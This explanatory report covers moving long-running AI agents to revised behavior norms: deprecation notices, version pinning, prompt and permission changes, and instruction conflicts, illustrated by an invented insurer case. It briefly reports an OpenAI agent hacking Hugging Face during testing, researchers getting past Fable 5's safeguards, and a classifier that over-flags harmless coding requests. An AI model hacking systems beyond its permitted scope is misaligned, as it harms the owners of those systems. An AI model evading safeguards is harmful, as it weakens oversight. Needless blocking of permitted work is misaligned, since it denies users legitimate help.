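# Moving Long-Running AI Agents and Their Users to Revised Behavior Norms

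## What an agent carries with it when its norms change

A long-running agent is an AI system that works on a task for hours to months, with pauses, using tools and stored state. A model, usually a large language model that a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains and serves, produces each step. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, for example, describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, as built for "long-running, project-scale work". Ordinary software called the harness assembles the text that the model reads, runs the tools and stores the history.

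A norm is a rule or standard for how an AI agent should behave. It might cover whether the agent may spend money without asking, how it should treat a teenager, or how much it should explain. A company can write a norm into a public document, a prompt or an internal policy, or train it into the model, and can later revise it. An agent that answers single questions and retains nothing between them can switch to the revised norm from one question to the next. But a long-running agent may be three weeks into a job when the norm changes, with notes it wrote under the old norm and people waiting for something it told them to expect.

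### Where a norm sits

The copy of a norm in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is the hardest to change. Nobody can look up a rule there or delete a line, so the provider has to train the model further or replace it. In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a version of its o4-mini model that was meant only to improve the length of the answers. It rolled that version back less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

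OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a comparable "constitution" for its Claude models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Spec as an interface, not an implementation, written primarily for people rather than the model. The Spec ranks instructions in descending order of authority as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. No one can override a Root rule in conversation, but a user can change a Guideline default, such as tone, without explicitly asking.

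The system prompt is text that the provider or an application's operator gives the model before the user writes anything. Editing it is an easy way to change a norm. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational by updating the system prompt.

Tool permissions and outside checks are limits in the software around the model. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) describes an example from the October 2026 Model Spec: a user lets the agent pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but the agent must still stop if the bank details have changed. If the $5,000 limit is only a written instruction, it depends on the model following it, whereas if the payment service rejects larger payments, the limit holds regardless of what is in the prompt.

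Persistent memory consists of the notes, preferences, facts and procedures that an agent stores and reads again in later sessions. A note that recommends confirming small payments at once looks like a fact about the job, but it is a copy of a rule and stays in memory after the rule changes. The October 2026 Spec has a new section on persistent memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should weigh how useful a stored item is against the risk that it is stale or misread, and should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference unless the user asks.

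The task history is the record of the current job, including its messages, tool results and plans. When it grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness can condense it. Engineers call this compaction, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relies on it. A condensed history may record that the agent agreed to a payment but omit the rule that allowed it. The history can also outlast the model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant or a GPT-5.4 model, so a newer model was continuing from answers an older one had written.

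Users' expectations exist outside the software, so engineers cannot edit them. OpenAI gives predictability as a reason for having defaults, since people can anticipate what the model will do without writing out instructions every time. They then plan around the behavior they expect.

A revision usually changes one of these places first and leaves the others as they were. A new system prompt reaches a model with the old training and an agent with the old notes, while a new model inherits the old prompt and the old transcript. The Spec has rules for some of the resulting conflicts. According to KIberblick, preferences that the model infers from context never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* discusses a user who has asked the model to stop them from ordering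 sweets on impulse. If the user later orders a lava cake, the model asks before placing the order, but it goes ahead if the user mentions the earlier rule and waives it. These rules determine which text the model should follow, but they do not affect a permission in a payment service or a customer who is waiting for money.

### How norms come to be revised

OpenAI reviews most revisions of the Model Spec internally. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI names four recurring inputs: public feedback, problems that staff notice in development and testing, changes in its behavior and safety policies, and new capabilities or products.

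Incidents add pressure to revise norms. OpenAI's update of October 29, 2026, which includes new guidance on human oversight, came after the company disclosed that one of its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions both events but does not say that one caused the other. Legal changes differ because an outside body sets the date. An insurance supervisor who required human approval of every payment would also decide when the rule took effect, whether or not anyone's agents were ready.

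Some changes in behavior are unintended. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem in two of its settings, and mistakenly did the same in a third. It restored the third setting on February 4, more than three weeks later.

The Model Spec update of August 18, 2026 is a good example of an ordinary revision. OpenAI clarified which relational interactions with teenagers are appropriate and how the model should handle false or unsupported premises. It added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not list the deletions in its release note, but its March 2026 essay includes an example of this type of guidance. The Spec had advised earlier models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, which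 newer models learn to do in training without the advice.

Such a deletion is harmless in the Spec itself. But a developer who copied the advice into a system prompt in 2024 may still have it there, and an agent may have a note to write out its arithmetic for every customer. Those copies stay in force until somebody finds them. These would only add a few unnecessary lines of text, but an outdated copy of a rule about money would do more harm.

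The August text was current for 72 days. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the October version by the need for good judgment where instructions do not explicitly cover a situation. OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values and dropped most of the detailed style guidance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company also made the control of side effects a user-level principle. According to thezvi, that principle had been at Root level. He regrets the demotion but finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. An agent that began a three-month job on August 1 would have finished it under its third version of the Spec.

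### Why consultation delivers revisions in batches

Public consultation takes longer than any of this. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four candidate answers to each and giving their reasons. They did not read the Spec. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers by the Spec's principles, and the two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers, and separately a model, turned them into proposed amendments, which went to internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

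The survey appears to have had a modest effect on the Spec. OpenAI published the findings on August 27, 2025 and held the adopted changes for its next Spec release, on September 12. In the release notes, OpenAI mentions public input only in part of one item, which covers clearer wording on the confidentiality of system and developer messages and "several other improvements". It does not credit the survey with the larger changes in that release, which were the separate Root level and two principles for agents, on staying within an agreed scope and on controlling side effects. OpenAI tied the agent principles to the release of ChatGPT Agent. The survey's limited influence fits OpenAI's warning that a proposal is less likely to succeed the higher in the hierarchy it reaches. OpenAI also did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so it could not be sure that the wording matched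 what they had meant.

Recruitment, ranking, drafting and review all have to finish before an amendment exists, and the amendment then waits for a release. Models keep changing in the meantime. The survey's baseline answers predated a change in how OpenAI's models respond near safety boundaries, so the behavior that participants judged was out of date by the time of publication.

The release notes show no revision of the Spec between December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. In those eight months OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, updated GPT-5.3 Instant twice in one month, and retired GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements, lists GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, along with a plan to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT's chat mode in December, less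 than six months after its launch. An agent that always runs on the current model may therefore change almost monthly under a standard that is revised a few times a year.

A batch of changes does have one advantage for the companies that run agents, since it gives them a single text and date to prepare for, but they have to watch for the update themselves. OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it would no longer write a blog post for every update.

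### A revised document and an unrevised model

Publishing a revised norm does not change a model already in service. On October 29, 2026, the day the new Spec was published, OpenAI also made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering, but only for some users. According to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, the change reached Free and Go users and people who had not signed in. On the paid Plus and Pro plans, it applied only to the model that ChatGPT can switch to once a subscriber reaches the message limit, while the main GPT-6 model stayed the same. A subscriber who reached the limit during a conversation could therefore start with the unchanged model and finish with one tuned differently.

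OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't fully follow the Spec, and its own tests put GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87% compliance. It usually writes the Spec for zero to three months in the future, so the text often describes behavior its models have yet to learn. OpenAI also says that training sometimes accidentally teaches behavior that contradicts the Spec, and that it cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. It adds that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong when circumstances change.

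An operator who reads a new specification as a description of its own agent will therefore be mistaken, perhaps for months. If the operator has tied the agent to a fixed model version, the new text will not change that model. The Spec also covers only the model, not product features such as memory and monitoring.

### An invented case: the insurer's claims agent

The insurer in this case and its numbers are invented. The insurer handles claims with an agent that runs on a provider's model. The agent is currently allowed to promise small payments on its own.

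On day 0 the provider gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the model. Requests to that model will fail after that. (OpenAI gave 30 days for GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT and 90 for o3.) The insurer also revises its norm on payments. From day 14, the switch date, the agent may not promise a payment until a person has approved it. The revised norm takes effect 46 days before the provider retires the old model.

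On day 14, the switch date, the agent has 400 open claims. Of these, 250 will end by day 28. The other 150 will run longer, but all will end by day 56, four days before the retirement. Thirty customers have been promised payments that the insurer has not yet made, and the agent's shared memory contains 6,000 notes.

| Place | What the insurer finds there on day 14 |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The same model as on day 13, with retirement due on day 60 |
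| Published specification | The provider's general principles, with nothing on this insurer's payments |
| System prompt | The sentence that lets the agent promise small payments |
| Tool permissions and outside checks | Whatever access the agent needed to make such promises unaided |
| Persistent memory | 6,000 notes, an unknown number of which repeat the superseded norm |
| Task history | 400 open claims that began under the superseded norm |
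| Users' expectations | 30 customers with an unpaid promise, and others who have come to expect a quick answer |

The insurer can rewrite the sentence in the system prompt in a minute. But when the agent next opens a claim from day 10, it may still find its own offer of a payment in the history and a note that recommends making one in the shared memory.

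## Setting the dates: notice, version pinning and retirement

The insurer set its revised norm to take effect on day 14, and the provider set the model's retirement for day 60. Whether the open claims finish between those dates depends on how long they run and how much notice the provider gives.

### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, the version of Claude Opus 4.5 dated November 1, 2025. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, `gpt-4-turbo-preview` was an alias for the snapshot `gpt-4-0125-preview` until both shut down in March 2026. An application that calls an alias can receive a different model without any change to its own code. Version pinning prevents this by tying a task or application to one snapshot,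 usually by calling the snapshot's full name.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is pinned to one version. Anthropic's undated `claude-opus-4-5` is only a second name for one fixed model and will retire with it, although it looks like an alias that moves to newer versions. Anthropic lists its newer models, starting with Claude Opus 4.6, only under undated names. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who had pinned `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` asked whether the coming shutdown covered that snapshot or the whole gpt-5-mini family. OpenAI had listed only the snapshot in August, but by November it listed both names, so both will stop working. The developer also quoted a notice that gave December 10 as the shutdown date, while OpenAI's documentation gives December 11.

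Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn, and retirement is the day requests to it start to fail. At Anthropic, a deprecated model still works and has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. Requests to a retired model on Anthropic's own API return a 404 error. OpenAI calls retirement "shutdown". GitHub (2026) uses "deprecation date" for the day it removes a model from Copilot, its coding assistant. A customer who read GitHub's term in Anthropic's sense would wrongly expect the model to keep working for weeks after that date.

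### Notice on paper and in practice

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Its older notices were often much longer, such as 189 days for Claude Opus 3 and 114 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. But all six notices it issued between December 2025 and November 2026 gave 60 to 62 days, so an operator should plan for only 60.

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, 2025, deprecated it on September 30, 2026, and retired it on November 30, 2026, after 427 days in service. Claude Opus 4.5 launched on November 24, 2025, and is due to be retired on January 22, 2027, after 424 days. Each model is therefore in service for about 14 months, and customers have notice of its retirement for the last two months.

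Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after launch. A model can remain available after that date. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 was October 15, 2026, but in early December the model was still active and Anthropic had not given notice of its retirement. Since at least 60 days must pass between notice and retirement, an operator could conclude that the model would normally remain available into February 2027.

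OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and at least three months for specialized variants and image models. Models with "preview" in their name may get as little as two weeks. The notice it actually gives is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than these periods.

| Model | Notice | Retirement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 |
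| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 182 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5-cyber-preview | November 5, 2026 | February 1, 2027 | 88 |

OpenAI lists GPT-5.3-Codex as an example of a specialized variant, yet gave it six months' notice. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appear to belong to the six-month group but got three months. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period. Its policy allows a faster timeline when safety or compliance concerns require one, and in August OpenAI promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases. By November, OpenAI had removed that sentence and added image models to the three-month group, so an operator who saved a copy of the policy in summer would have had outdated terms by autumn.

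The date also depends on where the customer buys the model. Anthropic's dates cover the platforms it operates, while Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of its service set their own. On July 31, 2026, GitHub gave 32 days' notice that it would drop Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Copilot on September 1. Anthropic had not yet deprecated either model, and Sonnet 4.5 left Copilot 90 days before Anthropic retired it. As an exception, GitHub let individual subscribers on annual plans keep Claude Sonnet 4.6. Letting existing arrangements continue under their old terms is called grandfathering.

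A company can also retire the same model on different dates in different products. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but will keep it available to developers until April 2027. An operator needs the date that applies to its contract and to how it accesses the model, and Anthropic warns cloud customers not to rely on an email for that date.

### Letting the platform choose the day

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, lets customers decide in advance what should happen when a model version ages. As of April 2026, Microsoft offered three settings for standard deployments:

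| Setting | When a new default version appears | When the current version retires |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out of automatic upgrades | Nothing changes | Requests fail |
| Upgrade once a new default is available | The deployment moves to it | The deployment moves to the current default if it has not already |
| Upgrade once the current version expires | Nothing changes | The deployment moves to the next available version |

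Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. It also keeps the previous major version available until its retirement, so customers can switch back if the upgrade causes problems.

Nagvekar (2026), in *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, recommends manual upgrades for high-risk or regulated uses, upgrades on expiry for important ones, and upgrades on a new default for low-risk ones. Upgrading on expiry is riskier for an agent with long tasks than for a chatbot, because every task still open on the retirement date changes model partway through, whether or not anyone has tested the new model on half-finished tasks. An operator who opts out of automatic upgrades gets errors instead, which are disruptive but hard to overlook. The insurer's claims involve money, so opting out is probably the better choice for it, provided that someone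 is responsible for watching the date. Nagvekar recommends a named owner for every application for this reason.

He also reports that an old version and its successor are not always available in the same region. This can prevent draining, which means keeping the old version running only until the tasks that began on it have ended. An operator whose data must stay in one region may be unable to run both versions, in which case it will have to move its open tasks to the successor at the same time as new ones.

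### What pinning protects and what it preserves

The case for pinning is that it lets a task finish under the assumptions it started with. MongoDB's *State & Persistence* (2026) reports that companies that have thought about suspended tasks want them resumed on the version they started with, with a narrow override for security-critical updates. This is MongoDB's description of its own customers, not a survey, and the company sells databases for storing such tasks. But the preference makes sense, since a new model may interpret the old plan differently.

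The drawback of pinning a task is that it also keeps the old norm. If the insurer pins everything, including the prompt, the agent may go on promising small payments without approval on all 400 open claims, in some cases until day 56. Two customers with identical losses would get different treatment because one reported a burst pipe on day 13 and the other on day 14.

Postponing the switch won't reduce the number of open tasks if demand is steady, because the business opens new tasks as fast as it closes old ones. If the insurer waited until day 21, it would still have about 400 open claims, and another week's customers would have started under the superseded norm. The number of open claims on the old version will fall only once the insurer stops starting new ones on it.

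A later date gives the insurer more time to test, warn customers and train the people who will approve payments. These are good reasons for delay if it has work planned for the extra days, but the insurer has to weigh them against the retirement date.

### What a fixed model version leaves free to change

Pinning a model fixes its weights, but the prompt, the harness and the default settings can still change. In spring 2026 all three changed in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, attributes the complaints to three changes in the surrounding software, not to any change in the models.

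On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Users could change the setting back, and Anthropic added reminders that they could, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7. An operator who had set the effort explicitly would not have depended on Anthropic's default.

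The March 26 change is the most relevant to long-running agents because it affected paused work. A session's history normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so the reasons for each step are available on later turns. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, but the cached text expires when a session is idle. Anthropic therefore decided to clear the old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, and then to resume sending the full history.

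Because of a bug, the harness also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current step disappeared. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

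The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on April 10, 15 days after introducing it. A claims agent spends much of its time waiting for documents or a surveyor, so nearly all its sessions would count as idle. With a bug like this, the agent would still have a record of holding back a payment, but not of its reasons.

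None of the three changes affected developers who called Anthropic's models through the API with their own harness. Developers who used Claude Code or the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, were affected even if they kept the same model throughout. They could have pinned the harness too, but a team that did so between March 26 and April 10 might have kept the bug after everyone else received the fix.

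MongoDB recommends treating the model, prompt and code as one bundle with a single version number, and letting a running task keep the bundle it started with. It says that code and prompt currently usually ship together, while the model and settings change separately. A paused task then resumes on whatever versions are live, which may be a combination nobody has tested. Even a complete bundle can't preserve everything. For example, a temporary access token may expire during a pause of several days, leaving the agent unable to use a tool on the customer's behalf.

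Providers also change the request format their models accept. Anthropic's API version of October 21, 2026 returns an error if a request includes temperature, top_p or top_k, three settings for how the model samples its words. In earlier API versions, Claude 4.7 and later models already reject non-default values. An operator who had set a temperature on Claude Opus 4.5 therefore can't move to Claude Opus 5.5, the recommended successor, just by changing the model name. The fix is small, but the operator has to make it within the 60 days, along with any other fixes the tests show are needed.

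### How much notice a change can bear

The right length of notice depends on how much harm another day under the old norm would do, compared with the harm of interrupting people's work. It differs greatly between a safety correction, an ordinary revision and a change of style.

An urgent safety correction can be made with only hours of notice, or none. If the insurer discovered that its agent was paying claims to bank accounts that fraudsters had substituted, every open claim would be another opportunity for theft. The operator should pause or correct those claims immediately, even if they are pinned. The override that MongoDB's customers ask for and OpenAI's safety exception both serve this purpose. However, customers cannot plan for changes made this way, and if a provider used the exception for changes that were merely convenient, the normal notice period would give customers little protection.

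The insurer's approval rule is an ordinary revision. The agent's small promises were acceptable on day 13, but the insurer now wants a person to check them. Notice for this kind of revision should be long enough to test the new behavior and let most open work finish, so task length is a better guide than any fixed number of days. Two weeks is ample for an agent whose tasks take an afternoon, but it leaves hundreds of claims open when each claim lasts six weeks. If a supervisor had set the date, the insurer would have to protect the open claims some other way.

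A change of style can usually wait until each task ends, since a customer loses nothing if the agent finishes a claim in the tone it started with, but the change still needs testing. On April 16, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and removed the instruction on April 20. It has since promised to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

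### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later it was no longer available. GitHub (2026) described it as a model for long, autonomous coding and knowledge work, so customers were likely to give it the tasks that an interruption would disrupt most.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed the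 need for the order, since weaker models could find the same flaws.

Willison (2026), in *13th June 2026*, recorded when he lost access by running a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time, but a request at 9:59 p.m. failed, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. That request returned a 404 error, the code Anthropic also returns for retired models, with a suggestion to use Claude Opus 4.8.

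Work already running on Fable 5 either stopped or moved to another model, depending on the product. Anthropic told developers that existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error and new sessions would start on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, according to am.ee's Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Amazon's cloud service revoked access for all users in all regions, according to its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), and GitHub suspended the model throughout Copilot.

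Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, switched some of its users to a different model. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) reproduces its notice that custom agents set to Fable 5 would use Opus 4.8 instead. Those agents could keep working, but on a model their owners had not selected. Most owners would probably want this for drafting documents. The insurer might prefer an error, because an untested model that took over a claim could make promises before anyone noticed the change.

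The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The model kept its name but had a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so an agent that returned to Fable 5 in July might get some of its responses from Opus 4.8, even though its configuration still named Fable 5.

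None of this broke Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice, which applies to retirements. Anthropic still lists Fable 5 as active, with retirement no sooner than June 9, 2027. A notice period limits what the provider may do for its own reasons, but it does not protect operators from a government order. To prepare for such an order, an operator needs a second model that it has already tested, as Nagvekar advises for every production application, and task records that survive when a session ends in an error.

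### How the EU treats models already on the market

Legislators face the same choice when they regulate products that people already use. Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to bring them into compliance. Providers of newer models get no extra time.

For many commercial models, the transition works like draining, because the old version is retired before the two-year deadline brings it under the new rules. On its own platforms, Anthropic has already retired every listed Claude model with a snapshot date before August 2025. OpenAI plans to shut down o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by the middle of January 2027. The deadline matters more for models whose weights anyone can download, since a provider can't retire the copies.

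The Act takes a different approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As amended in 2026, it generally exempts systems that were in service before the high-risk duties began to apply, until someone significantly changes their design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. The exemption protects people who invested under the earlier law, but also gives them a reason not to improve old systems. An operator who pins tasks without an end date creates the same incentive on a smaller scale.

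### The insurer's four days

The insurer plans to start new claims on the replacement model from day 14 and let existing claims finish on the old model, which retires on day 60. The longest claims take 42 days, so one opened just before the switch can last until day 56. The insurer's margin is the retirement date minus the switch date and the length of the longest task, or 60 − 14 − 42 = 4 days.

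Each day of delay in the switch shortens that margin by a day. If the replacement model fails a test and the insurer needs another week, the switch moves to day 21 and the last old claims may run until day 63, three days after requests start to fail. Claims opened from day 18 onward are at risk if they take the full six weeks. The shortfall would be the same if the insurer read the provider's notice a week late and still needed 14 days to prepare.

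The claim itself can also cause a delay. If a surveyor's report arrives a week late, a claim due to end on day 56 ends on day 63, even though the insurer switched on time. The insurer chooses the switch date but has little control over the surveyor, so four days is a small margin for work that depends on outsiders.

The revised norm and the new model need not start together. If the replacement is ready by day 10, the insurer could start new claims on it then and keep day 14 for the payment rule. The last claims on the old model would then end by day 52, which doubles the margin to eight days. Switching models after the rule changes is riskier. If the insurer changes the rule on day 14 but keeps starting claims on the old model for another week, it will miss the provider's retirement date.

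Other notice periods would give a very different result for the same claims:

| Length of notice | Days | Latest switch date for a 42-day claim |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's for GPT-5 | 183 | Day 141 |
| OpenAI's for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 92 | Day 50 |
| Anthropic's minimum | 60 | Day 18 |
| GitHub's for Copilot in summer 2026 | 32 | None |
| OpenAI's possible minimum for previews | 14 | None |

These dates leave no margin, so a careful operator would choose earlier ones. With 32 days' notice, the longest claims would outlast the model even if the insurer started using a new model for new claims on the day of the announcement. The insurer would then have to move the unfinished claims to the new model.

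## Delivering the revised norm: prompt, permissions or new model

An operator can change how an agent behaves by switching to a new model, but this is usually the slowest way. The operator can also put the revised norm in the text that the model reads, change what the agent's tools are allowed to do, or have another system check the agent's actions. The insurer could do any of these last three on day 14 without waiting for its provider.

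| Method | Speed | Reaches a running session? | Reliability | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Minutes | Depends on the harness | The model may misread or overlook it | Restore the old text, though open sessions may keep the new one |
| Message added to a session | Minutes | Yes, if the model accepts it | The model may misread or overlook it | Add another message that withdraws it |
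| Changed tool permissions | Minutes, once the session allows it | Yes, in some harnesses | Firm for that tool only | Restore the earlier settings |
| Check in an outside service | At once | Yes | Firm for every action that passes through the service | Turn the check off |
| Newly trained model | Weeks or months | Only if the harness can swap models | Varies, and other behavior may change too | Return to the old snapshot, until it retires |

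A written instruction can cover anything the agent does, including what it tells customers, but the model has to apply it correctly every time. If the agent broke a written rule in one claim out of a hundred, the insurer could expect about four breaches across its 400 open claims. A permission or an outside check covers only specific actions, but it doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

### Changing a running session in Claude Managed Agents

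In Claude Managed Agents, a developer defines an agent's tasks, tools and guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent on its own infrastructure. The service launched in public beta, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*. Each job runs in a session, which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result. An operator can reconstruct a whole run from this log, but adding a revised rule leaves the agent's earlier decisions in it.

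Editing the agent's system prompt affects only sessions that start afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, a session's system prompt, model and skills (reusable instructions for particular kinds of work) can't change while the session lasts. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, every update to a voice agent likewise creates a new version that nobody can alter.

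If each of the insurer's claims ran in its own session, a new system prompt on day 14 would reach none of the 400 open claims. A claim opened on day 13 could keep the old sentence about small payments until day 55. If the insurer published a faulty prompt on day 14 and corrected it on day 15, the claims opened in between would keep the faulty text for up to six weeks.

In Anthropic's *Update Agent*, an update that doesn't specify a model keeps the current one, so the insurer can revise the prompt without switching models.

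During a session, the operator can change the agent's tools and its MCP servers, the programs that connect it to outside systems such as a payment service. These changes can include permission policies and web settings such as lists of blocked sites. Each change applies to one session, so the insurer would need a script to make it in all 400.

The script has to send the complete list of tools, because the new list replaces the old one. If it sent only the revised payment tool, the agent would lose every other tool on the list, perhaps including the one for reading claim documents. Anthropic advises developers to retrieve the current list, edit it and send the whole list back. A saved copy of the original makes the change easy to undo.

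The session must also be idle, meaning the agent is waiting for input, as a claims agent usually is. If the agent is working, the operator can send an interrupt and wait for the agent to stop. But an interrupt doesn't end a workflow run, a job that can stay open while the session is idle. The update returns an error until every run has ended.

The operator can wait for the runs to finish or send a message asking the agent to stop them. In an emergency, the operator may therefore need the agent's cooperation to restrict the agent's tools. A block in the payment service avoids this problem because it works whatever state the session is in.

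Operators must plan for some limits before a session starts. They can change an existing budget for a session's running costs, as long as the new cap exceeds what the session has already spent, but they can't add a budget to a session created without one. If the insurer decided in week three to limit the cost of the agent's work on each claim, it could not use this feature on sessions that had started without a budget.

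None of these settings controls what the agent tells a customer. To change that, the insurer can append a system message to the session, if the model accepts one. The agent's context then contains both the original instruction, which lets it promise small payments, and a later one that forbids such promises.

### When two instructions in the context disagree

Under the Model Spec of October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), a model should resolve such conflicts by first gathering every instruction that might apply. It should then set aside any that conflict with a higher authority, any that seem to be mistakes, and any that a later message at the same level supersedes. A later instruction supersedes an earlier one by contradicting it, overriding it or making it irrelevant. OpenAI has since revised the Spec three times, but KIberblick's account of the October 2026 version includes the same rule about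 later instructions.

On an OpenAI model, the insurer's prompt would have developer authority and the customer's messages would have user authority. A developer message on day 14 forbidding unapproved promises would override the permission in the original prompt, and the customer could not restore it by asking. But if a supervisor typed the new rule into the customer's chat, it would count as a user message, so it could not override the insurer's prompt, and the customer could cancel it in the next message.

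The agent's own earlier messages have no authority. If it offered a customer a payment on day 10, that offer does not permit it to make another on day 15. Whether the insurer should honor the first offer is a separate question.

A new instruction supersedes only what it conflicts with, so its wording matters. If the insurer adds "Payments need human approval," the agent could read this as a rule only about sending money and keep promising payments. Under the Spec, when the model can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, it should lean toward treating the earlier context as still relevant. An ambiguous revision could therefore leave the old rule in force. The insurer would be safer naming the old permission, withdrawing it and stating that the new rule covers promises as well as payments.

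Some operators may prefer to keep their rules in a manual that the agent consults, because an edit then applies in every session the next time the agent opens the manual. But under the Spec, text retrieved through a tool has no authority by default. OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, provided this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The insurer should not rely on this exception for decisions about money, so it should explicitly instruct the agent in its prompt to follow the manual.

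A changed manual can also make an agent suspect an attack. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks the model to follow security instructions on a company wiki. One step turns off two-factor authentication, so the model asks the user to confirm before doing anything. A revision that loosens a control is probably more likely to raise this suspicion than the insurer's revision, which tightens one.

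The Spec also requires sub-agents to stay within the scope that the user or developer agreed with the main agent, and to respect later changes to it, including orders to stop. Every scope must have a time limit, after which the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope. If the insurer had authorized its agent to act for two weeks at a time, the authorization for every open claim would have come up for renewal by day 28.

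An operator can't use the prompt to replace the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 text, a model should follow the version used in its training and ignore earlier and later ones. If a developer pasted a newer Spec into the prompt, the pasted text would have only developer authority and could not override the Root and System rules the model had learned.

These are OpenAI's rules for its own models. An operator using Claude can't assume that a later system message will settle a conflict the same way, so it has to test this on sessions that contain both instructions.

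### Training the norm into a model

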